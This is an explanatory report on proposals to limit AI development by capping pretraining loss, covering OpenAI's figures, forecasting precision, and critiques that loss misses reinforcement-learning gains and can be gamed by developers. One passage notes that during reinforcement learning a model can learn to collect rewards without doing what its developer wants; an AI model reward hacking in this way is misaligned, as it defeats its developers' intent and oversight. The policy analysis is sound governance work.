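Loss is much easier to forecast than a benchmark score, so a developer could set its limit in terms of loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for this on 22 November and published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on developers to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase, and suggested using Pachocki's measure to define those limits (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

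overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI measured these losses on held-out code from its own codebase, so they are not comparable with the losses on general text given earlier.

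The next step, a fall in pretraining loss from 0.76 to 0.70, could come soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. That drop would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

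The evidence on forecasting supports one of Pachocki's points, that a developer could keep to such a limit. Marin's large runs finished within 1 percent of their forecast losses. If OpenAI's forecasts had a standard deviation of 1 percent, a margin of only 0.016 would keep the risk of crossing a limit of 0.70 to 1 percent. That margin is about five weeks of progress at the 2026 rate. But no published method can forecast a dangerous skill that precisely when extrapolating far.

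The harder problem is to say what a given loss means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote of OpenAI's graph that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Fitted curves from loss to score can predict this for a few benchmarks, but only within one recipe, and reinforcement learning changes the recipe. A limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 is 12 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. The index also rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with almost no change in loss, according to 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's reply.

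Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured how quickly public reasoning models improve when loss stays the same. Among models with the same loss, Epoch AI's capability index rose 52 percent as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that carried over to the leading closed models, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, and it might slow progress by less because developers would put more effort into other improvements. A cap meant to hold capability constant would have to become stricter every year.

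The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but two broad capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Part of the break could also be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI used a small held-out data set and changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though he doubts that measurement explains the shape of the graph.

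A limit based on loss would leave out reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks it would also be easy to game and would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. That stage has its own alignment problems, because a model can learn to collect rewards without doing what its developer wants. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also reports from the same reply that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

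Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text containing one, yet could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might struggle to judge a change of tokenizer or training objective. Larsen and colleagues also warn that developers would accumulate unused improvements during a pause and could catch up very quickly afterwards. They still favour the proposal because it would gain time and developers could amend the standard, but they think other ways of slowing down would be better.

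The evidence supports Kaplan's point about what loss leaves out, but it also shows a problem with capability limits, which is that developers cannot accurately forecast the relevant scores before a run. Forecasts of reinforcement-learning curves have extrapolated less than threefold in compute, and the graded forecasts of agent scores were off by 14 to 20 points. Capability limits therefore have to rely mostly on tests of existing models, and outsiders may find those tests hard to check. Anthropic's index, for example, draws mostly on internal benchmarks and is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*.

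Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests, since Pachocki would combine loss with other measurements and Kaplan accepts loss as a forecasting tool. A loss limit suits the decision to start pretraining, when the developer has only a forecast. The base model's loss no longer changes during reinforcement learning, so the decision to continue has to depend on capability tests. Training has to pause for these tests often enough that each forecast covers only a short stretch of training.
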